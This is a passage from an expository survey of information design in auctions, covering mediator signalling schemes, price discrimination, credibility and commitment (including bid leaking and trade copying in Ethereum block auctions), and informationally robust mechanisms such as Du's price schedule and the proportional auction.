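Even a scheme that gives up on efficiency cannot guarantee bidders more than half the benchmark. Suppose bidder 1's value is 1.0203 or 1.0101, bidder 2's is 1 or 0.99, and each bidder has the higher of its two values with probability 0.99. The benchmark is about 0.0002. If the seller charges bidder 1 the higher price, it gains about 0.01 when bidder 1 accepts and loses about 0.01 when bidder 1 refuses, because it then sells to bidder 2 for 1. It will therefore offer the lower price only if bidder 1 is about as likely to have the lower value as the higher one. Bidder 1 has the lower value in 1% of auctions, so the mediator can obtain a discount of 0.01 for a high-value bidder in only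 about another 1%. This gives bidders 0.0001. Signals that lead the seller to offer the discount only when bidder 2 has the lower value rely on the same rare cases, and do no better in the limit as the gaps between the values shrink.

### Schemes that approximate the benchmark

When bidders' values come from the same distribution and it is regular in Myerson's sense, the mediator can make the auction efficient without hurting bidders. If every value is below the reserve price, the mediator tells the seller who has the highest value and what it is, and the seller charges that bidder exactly their value. Otherwise, the mediator says only that somebody's value is at least the reserve, and the seller runs the same auction as before. With two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1], welfare rises from 7/12 to 2/3. Bidders still get 1/6, so the seller takes the whole gain.

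To pass some of it on, Alijani and colleagues choose one bidder to serve as a fallback for the seller and divide that bidder's possible values into segments, as in the one-buyer case. Suppose two bidders are each worth 1 or 3 with equal probability. Without signals, the seller charges 3, earns 9/4 and leaves bidders nothing, and the benchmark is 1/4. The mediator now picks a bidder at random, names them, and sends one of two signals about their value:

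- "Low" goes out whenever the value is 1 and half the time when it is 3. A third of the bidders behind this signal are worth 3, so the seller is willing to charge them 1.
- "High" goes out in the remaining cases, and the seller charges 3.

After "low", the seller offers the item to the other bidder at 3 and, if that bidder declines, to the named bidder at 1. With probability 1/8, the named bidder values the item at 3 and buys it at 1, for a gain of 2. The bidders' total expected gain is therefore 1/4, the full benchmark. This works for any number of identical bidders with two possible values.

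With more values and many bidders, a bidder picked at random usually does not value the item highly. Picking the highest bidder also fails, because the seller would know that this bidder's value exceeds all the others and would raise the price to at least the second-highest value. Alijani and colleagues compromise by choosing a number t, naming the t highest bidders and announcing the next-highest value. The mediator picks its fallback at random from the t named bidders and divides into segments only the part of that bidder's value above the announced value.

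For identical regular distributions, the better of this scheme and silence gives bidders a constant fraction of the benchmark, however many bidders there are. The constant in the proof is about 1/1900, so the theorem gives little indication of how large the loss is. For arbitrary distributions, the guarantee is weaker. With n bidders and K possible values, the benchmark can exceed what bidders get by a factor of order n·log n or K², whichever is smaller. The authors compare naming the top bidders to pre-certification by a government agency, or to an estate agent who shows a listing only to chosen buyers.

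### Budgets and deadlines

The one-buyer guarantee can also fail because of what the buyer privately knows. *Optimal Price Discrimination for Randomized Mechanisms* (Ko and Munagala, 2022) shows that it still holds when there is a known limit on the price. Suppose a buyer values the item at 1 or 3 with equal probability and nobody can pay more than 2. Without signals, the seller's best menu offers the item for 2 or a half chance of it for 0.5, and earns 1.25. The mediator can make this lottery unnecessary by putting every buyer with value 1 and half of those with value 3 into one segment, where a price of 1 is optimal, and the rest into another, where the seller charges 2. Revenue is still 1.25, the item always sells, and buyer surplus rises from 0.5 to 0.75.

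The guarantee also holds when the buyer has a private deadline, after which the item is worthless to them. The best menu without signals can then be enormous, but the mediator can divide buyers into segments so that in each one a single price is optimal and always sells. The mediator must hide information about deadlines as well as values, because segmenting the buyers with each deadline separately leaves them with too little surplus.

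The guarantee fails if the buyer's budget is private. Ko and Munagala give cases with only two values and two budgets in which the seller gets almost all the surplus whenever the signals ensure that the item always sells. Their result assumes that the seller can charge buyers before they know whether they will get the item.

### Fairness among buyers

When the guarantee holds, there are usually many ways to reach it, and they divide the surplus differently. In *The Limits of Price Discrimination*, Bergemann and colleagues show that charging the lowest value in each indifference segment leaves no buyer worse off than the single price would. In the three-value example, buyers with values of 1, 2 and 3 gain 0, 1/3 and 5/3 on average, compared with 0, 0 and 1 under the single price.

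But a buyer with a higher value can gain less than one with a lower value. Banerjee, Munagala and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Price Discrimination*, give an example with values of 1, 2, 5 and 6, all equally likely. Under one set of segments that maximizes total buyer surplus, buyers with value 2 gain 0.6 on average and buyers with value 5 gain only 0.4. Under another set with the same total buyer surplus, they gain 1/7 and 10/7.

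Banerjee and colleagues look for segments that do well by every reasonable measure of the buyers' welfare, including the total, the geometric mean and the gain of the worst-off buyer. A reasonable measure here is one that depends on the buyers' gains but not on who receives them, never falls when a buyer gains, and favours more balanced divisions. Each segment in their solution contains at most two values. If the values are v and a higher v′, a share v/v′ of the segment has the higher one, so the seller is willing to charge v and everyone buys. To form the segments, the mediator splits the buyers at each value in half, uses one half as the lower value in a segment and the other as the higher, and matches them starting with the lowest values. A final adjustment ensures that buyers with higher values never gain less than buyers with lower ones.

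By any of these measures, the result is at least an eighth of the best that any segments could achieve. No scheme can guarantee a factor below 1.5, and schemes that maximize total buyer surplus cannot guarantee any constant factor. Being fair to buyers with low values therefore means letting the seller earn more than it would without signals.

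## When commitment or the chosen equilibrium fails

The schemes described so far assume that the mediator follows its announced rule and that bidders play the equilibrium the mediator prefers. But a mediator who profits from high prices has a reason to break the rule, and bidders may gain by playing a different equilibrium.

### A false "high" signal

Suppose five bidders have independent values, uniform on [0,1], that they don't know. A platform that earns a percentage of the price promises to tell each bidder privately whether their value is above 1/2 ("high") or below it ("low"). In a second-price auction, bidders then bid 3/4 after hearing "high" and 1/4 after hearing "low". The price is 3/4 if at least two bidders hear "high", which has probability 26/32, and 1/4 otherwise, so it averages 0.656.

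The platform earns more by telling everyone "high". If the bidders believe it, the winner always pays 3/4 for an item worth 1/2 on average.

Bidders who understand the platform's incentives will not believe its messages. If they expect it to send "high" to a share ℓ of the low-value bidders, they estimate their value at (3/4 + ℓ/4)/(1 + ℓ) after seeing "high". As long as ℓ is below 1, "high" still leads to higher bids than "low", so the platform wants to send it more often. When ℓ reaches 1, "high" carries no information and everyone bids 1/2. The average price falls from 0.656 to 0.5, so the platform earns less than it would if it could not lie.

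Bidders can still believe a claim about how they rank, even when they would not believe a claim about how much the item is worth to them. Suppose the platform tells the two bidders with the highest values that they are the top two. Each estimates their value at 3/4 and bids that, so the price is 3/4. Naming two other bidders would lead to the same price, so the platform gains nothing by lying.

### Audits, reputation and proof

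An outsider may be able to count a mediator's messages without being able to check each one. In *Credible Persuasion*, Lin and Liu call a disclosure rule credible if the sender cannot gain by changing which messages go with which facts while still sending each message as often as before.

In the example, auditing how often each bidder hears "high" is not enough, because the platform could send "high" to exactly two or three bidders in every auction. Each bidder would then hear it half the time, and the price would always be 3/4. An audit that also records how many bidders heard "high" in each auction would stop this. The price depends only on that number, so the platform would gain nothing by sending messages to the wrong bidders. Counting messages works less well when the sender's payoff also depends on the facts. Lin and Liu show that in a market for lemons, where the seller gives up more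 by selling a good item, the seller cannot credibly disclose anything useful.

Reputation can also keep the platform honest. Suppose bidders ignore all its messages once they catch it lying. A lie raises the price by at most 0.5 once, while losing the bidders' trust lowers it by 0.156 in every later auction. If the platform values each auction 1% less than the one before, the later losses have a present value of about 15.5, so lying is unprofitable if the chance of being caught is at least 3.2%. A winner who heard "high" and finds the item worth 0.2 knows the platform lied. But an advertiser who hears that a viewer will click with probability 0.75 learns little from one missed click, and can detect the lie only over many auctions.

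If the platform can prove what each value is, it cannot lie, but it can stay silent. Bidders then take silence as bad news, so the platform ends up proving every value. Its reports are honest again, but it can no longer pool different values under the same message.

The auctioneer may also lie about the bids. In a second-price auction with bids of 0.8 and 0.5, it can tell the winner that the second bid was 0.79, and the winner cannot check. Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call an auction credible if the auctioneer cannot gain by breaking the rules in ways that no single bidder could detect. Among revenue-maximizing auctions in which only winners pay, for bidders with symmetric independent private values, the first-price auction is the only credible sealed-bid format, and the ascending auction is the only credible format in which bidders have a dominant strategy.

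### Selling space in Ethereum blocks

Ethereum is a blockchain, a shared ledger that a network of computers updates one block of transactions at a time. The order of the transactions is worth money. For example, a trader whose transaction comes right after a large purchase can profit from the price change it causes.

Two auctions allocate this value. In the first, traders called searchers look for such opportunities and send their transactions, with a sealed tip, to firms called builders, who assemble blocks. In the second, builders bid for the right to have their block added next. The seller is the proposer, the network participant whose turn it is to add a block, and intermediaries called relays usually run the auction. In both auctions, whoever receives the bids can misuse them.

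Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect Commitment in Maximal Extractable Value Auctions*, study the first auction, where a builder can see the winning searcher's trade, copy it, and put its own version in the block. Standard protections then cancel the searcher's transaction, so the searcher loses the profit but pays no tip.

Suppose a searcher values an opportunity at 100 and would bid 60 in an honest auction, but the builder could capture 74 by copying it. If the builder copies with probability ε, a bid of 60 gains the winner 40 with probability 1 − ε. A bid of 74 removes the builder's gain from copying and earns the searcher 26 for certain, which is better once ε exceeds 35%. In the model, a builder that can always capture more than the competitive bid earns the most by always copying, because the threat makes searchers pay 74. But the model holds the number of searchers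 fixed, so it doesn't account for those who would leave.

Adadurov and colleagues apply the model to 2.2 million transactions from September 2024 to August 2025. To estimate how much of each type of opportunity a builder could capture, they use the share of the value that searchers tip on the largest ones.

| Type of opportunity | Tips paid ($ million) | Extra value a copying builder could take ($ million) |
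|---|---|---|
| Sandwich (trading just before and just after someone else's trade) | 57.8 | 7.3 |
| Arbitrage between exchanges | 18.3 | 24.3 |
| Backrun (trading just after someone else's trade) | 18.3 | 5.5 |
| Liquidation (closing a borrower's failing loan) | 7.0 | 12.4 |
| All | 101.3 | 49.4 |

Searchers already bid away most of the value of sandwiches, so copying them would add little. The study estimates that builders could have taken $49.4 million, but it does not show that any did. The estimate also assumes that searchers tip about 74% on large arbitrage trades because they fear being copied, though ordinary competition could also explain those tips. The risk is still real because the two largest builders handled about 86% of the transactions, which leaves few alternatives for a searcher who distrusts them.

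### A seller that leaks bids

Mazorra, Pan and Schlegel (2026) study the second auction in *Competing Auctions in Intermediated Markets*. They work at Flashbots, which takes part in this market. Glamsterdam, a forthcoming Ethereum upgrade, will let builders bid directly to the proposer, without a relay. Mazorra and colleagues show that relays could not then sustain a second-price auction, because bidders would move to the sealed first-price channel. Their result assumes that this channel stays sealed.

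Some builders have faster connections and can still bid after the others have finished. The proposer could show them the earlier bids. Builders know their own values, so a leak changes how much they need to bid but not what a block is worth to them.

With one fast builder, the proposer has no reason to leak an earlier bid. A fast builder that sees a bid of 0.5 matches it exactly and wins the tie, whereas one that has to guess sometimes bids more. With two or more fast builders, a leaked bid acts as a reserve price and makes them compete harder. For example, with one slow and two fast builders whose values are uniform on [0,1], everyone bids two-thirds of their value if the fast builders expect sealed bidding.

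1. If the slow builder bid 0.6, keeping quiet brings in 0.606 on average and leaking brings in 0.621.
2. If the slow builder bid 0.3, keeping quiet brings in 0.465 and leaking only 0.414. The proposer therefore leaks only high bids at first.
3. The fast builders then learn from silence that the slow bid was low, and bid less. This makes it worthwhile to leak somewhat lower bids too, and so on down.

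Mazorra and colleagues prove that with at least two fast builders and at least one slow one, the proposer always leaks something in equilibrium. The slow builder anticipates this. If the proposer shows its bid to both fast builders, it still bids two-thirds of its value, but it wins less than half as often:

| One slow and two fast builders, values uniform on [0,1] | Sealed bids | Slow builder's bid leaked |
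|---|---|---|
| Proposer's revenue | 0.500 | 0.457 |
| Slow builder's chance of winning | 33% | 15% |
| Each fast builder's chance of winning | 33% | 43% |
| Slow builder's average gain | 0.083 | 0.037 |
| Each fast builder's average gain | 0.083 | 0.117 |

Once the proposer has the bids, it is tempted to leak them, though it would be better off if it could not. Mazorra and colleagues prove that when values come from a regular distribution, a proposer who can commit in advance does at least as well by keeping bids sealed as by showing them to any group of builders. They suggest three ways to commit: large staking pools can rely on their reputation because they propose repeatedly, secure hardware can hide the bids, or a relay can promise to keep them sealed. The relay would then face the same commitment problem as the proposer. Leaks also tend to concentrate the market because they reward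 speed.

### When bidders play the worst equilibrium

Even a mediator who keeps every promise cannot choose which equilibrium the bidders play. This matters because some equilibria of the second-price auction yield zero revenue. For example, with two bidders whose values are uniform on [0,1] and no reserve price, there is an equilibrium in which bidder 1 always bids 1 and bidder 2 always bids 0.

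Signals cannot prevent this, because no estimate exceeds 1 whatever bidders learn, so the same bids remain an equilibrium. A mediator who can choose the equilibrium can bring in up to 2/3 in this auction, but one who expects the worst equilibrium gets 0 under every information structure.

To state the problem in general, write C for the mediator's rule for sending messages, E(C) for the set of equilibria that the rule allows, and V(C, b) for the mediator's payoff in equilibrium b. So far the mediator has solved

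max over C of [max over b in E(C) of V(C, b)],

and bid recommendations were enough to find the answer. A cautious mediator instead solves

max over C of [min over b in E(C) of V(C, b)].

Recommendations are no longer enough for this max-min problem. Merging all the signals that lead to the same bid, as in the earlier argument, keeps the intended equilibrium but may add bad equilibria that the separate signals had ruled out.

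An example from Bergemann and Morris shows how. Two players each choose whether to invest. Investing gains 1/2 if the other player also invests and loses 1 if not. In a rare good state, which has probability 1% and which player 1 can recognize, player 1 gains 1/2 regardless. The mediator wants at least one player to invest and sends signals that form a chain:

1. Player 1 invests in the good state.
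2. Player 2 receives a signal under which the good state has a probability just over 2/3, and so invests.
3. In some of the bad cases where player 2 receives this signal, player 1 receives one that makes it just over 2/3 likely that player 2 has it. Player 1 therefore invests too, and so on.

The chain makes investment certain in almost 2% of cases, whatever equilibrium the players expect. If the mediator replaces all these signals with the word "invest", a player 2 who hears it thinks the probability that player 1 is in the good state is only about 1/2. There is then an equilibrium in which player 1 invests only in the good state and player 2 never invests.

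In the second-price auction, the seller can instead change the rules slightly. Brooks and Du (2025), in *Informational Robustness in Mechanism Design*, suggest adding a secret random reserve price with a small probability. If the seller adds a reserve in 1% of auctions and draws it uniformly from [0,1], a bidder with value 0.5 who always bids 1 loses on average 0.00125 more per auction than by bidding 0.5. Bidding one's value is then strictly better, and once bidder 1 does so, bidder 2 has a reason to compete.

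It is unclear whether bidders would respond to such a small loss. Brooks and Du cite a 1990 argument by Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn that these equilibria are a realistic way to collude in repeated auctions, with bidders taking turns to bid high. *Information-Robust Optimal Auctions* (2022) avoids the problem by assumption, considering only equilibria in which nobody uses a dominated strategy.

### Auctions that guarantee revenue

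A seller who does not know what bidders have learned, or which equilibrium they will play, can look for the auction with the highest guarantee. An auction's guarantee is its lowest expected revenue across all information structures and equilibria. Finding the auction with the highest guarantee is the seller's max-min problem. Its inner problem is to minimize a given auction's expected revenue over Bayes correlated equilibria. The same minimization gave the first-price auction's revenue floor.

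*Robust Mechanisms Under Common Valuation* (Songzi Du, 2016) solves the problem for one buyer. When the value is uniform on [0,1], a posted price of p guarantees revenue of only p(1 − 2p), because the buyer may know only whether the value is above 2p. A buyer who learns that it is below 2p estimates it at p and may refuse to buy. The best posted price is 1/4, which guarantees 1/8.

Du's mechanism lets the buyer choose a probability of getting the item and charges more for each additional bit of probability. In the uniform case, the price per unit of probability rises from 0.204 for the first bit to 0.715 for the last.

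1. The buyer keeps adding probability until the price of the next bit reaches their estimate w. Under Du's exponential formula for the price, a buyer with an estimate between 0.204 and 0.715 then pays a total of 0.796 × (w − 0.204). Buyers with higher estimates get the item for certain and pay 0.407, and those with lower estimates pay nothing.
2. The payment is therefore never less than 0.796 × (min(w, 0.715) − 0.204), which is negative for the lowest estimates.
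3. The function min(w, 0.715) is concave, so its average is lowest when the estimates are as spread out as possible, which means that they equal the values. Its average is then 0.459, so revenue is at least 0.204.

No mechanism can guarantee more. Roesler and Szentes found an information structure for this buyer under which no selling method earns more than 0.204.

| One buyer, value uniform on [0,1] | Buyer knows the value | Buyer knows nothing | Worst case |
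|---|---|---|---|
| Posted price 1/2 | 0.250 | 0 or 0.500 | 0 |
| Posted price 1/4 | 0.188 | 0.250 | 0.125 |
| Du's price schedule | 0.220 | 0.236 | 0.204 |

The guarantee costs the seller little if the buyer knows the value, but a seller who was sure the buyer knew nothing could have earned more than twice as much.

With several bidders who share a common value, Du's mechanism splits the item according to their demands. If two bidders ask for probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, they receive 0.55 and 0.25, and the item stays unsold with probability 0.2. Each bidder's payment depends only on their own demand, as in an all-pay auction. As the number of bidders grows, the guarantee approaches the item's full expected value, which the first-price auction's guarantee does not. For a uniform common value, the derivation that gave a first-price floor of 1/6 for two bidders gives (N − 1)/(4N − 2) for N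 bidders, which stays below 1/4, half the expected value.

Du's mechanism is not the best possible for a fixed number of bidders above one. Bergemann, Brooks and Morris (2016) found the best mechanism for two bidders and two possible values, and Brooks and Du (2021), in *Optimal Auction Design with Common Values*, found it for any number of bidders and general distributions. In their proportional auction, bidders bid for shares of the item. They receive the shares they ask for if there is enough, and otherwise the item is divided in proportion to their bids. Everyone pays the same price per unit, which depends on the sum of the bids. For two bidders and a uniform common value, this auction guarantees revenue of at least 56% of the expected value, or 0.28, compared with 0.167 for the first-price auction.

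Brooks and Du (2024), in *On the Structure of Informationally Robust Optimal Mechanisms*, show that an auction has the highest possible guarantee by comparing that guarantee with the potential of an information structure, which is the most a seller could earn under that structure with any auction and any equilibrium. No guarantee can exceed any potential, since both cover the case where the seller runs that auction under that information structure. If a guarantee equals a potential, no other auction can guarantee more. For the proportional auction, the matching information structure gives bidders independent signals, and the item's expected value depends only on the sum of those signals.

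These auctions have practical drawbacks. The item may go unsold even though everyone values it, and in the proportional auction bidders do not know the unit price when they bid. The closest real example Brooks and Du found is the voucher auctions that privatized Soviet state assets in the 1990s.

### Is the worst case worth planning for?

With one buyer, a mediator working for the buyer would choose the information structure that is worst for the seller, because the structure that Roesler and Szentes found is also best for the buyer. But *Information Design in Optimal Auctions* (2020) shows that with two or more buyers, the best structure for buyers need not be the worst for the seller. The worst case may then require a mediator that wants to hurt the seller more than it wants to help the buyers, which leaves it open to the objection that no mediator has that aim.

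A second objection is that bidders in the model understand the information structure perfectly while the seller knows nothing about it, so the seller could ask them to describe it. Brooks and Du reply that information structures only approximate how people behave, and that real bidders could not describe theirs. They concede that assuming so much ignorance is as extreme as assuming that the seller knows everything.

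In their 2025 survey, Brooks and Du defend designing for the worst case mainly as a way to find auctions that still work when the seller's model is wrong. Side-bets can fail in that situation. In the example where two bidders each value the item at 10 or 100, a bidder with value 10 receives 30 if the rival reports 10 and pays 60 if the rival reports 100. This bet is fair only if the two values are equal with probability 2/3. If the true probability is 0.6, the bidder loses 6 on average and stays out.

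The guarantees still depend on the seller knowing the distribution of the common value. If the seller has that distribution wrong, the guarantee changes at worst in proportion to the error. *Revenue Guarantee Equivalence between Dominant-Strategy and Bayesian Mechanisms* (2026) looks at the reverse case, in which bidders know their own private values and the seller is unsure how those values are distributed.
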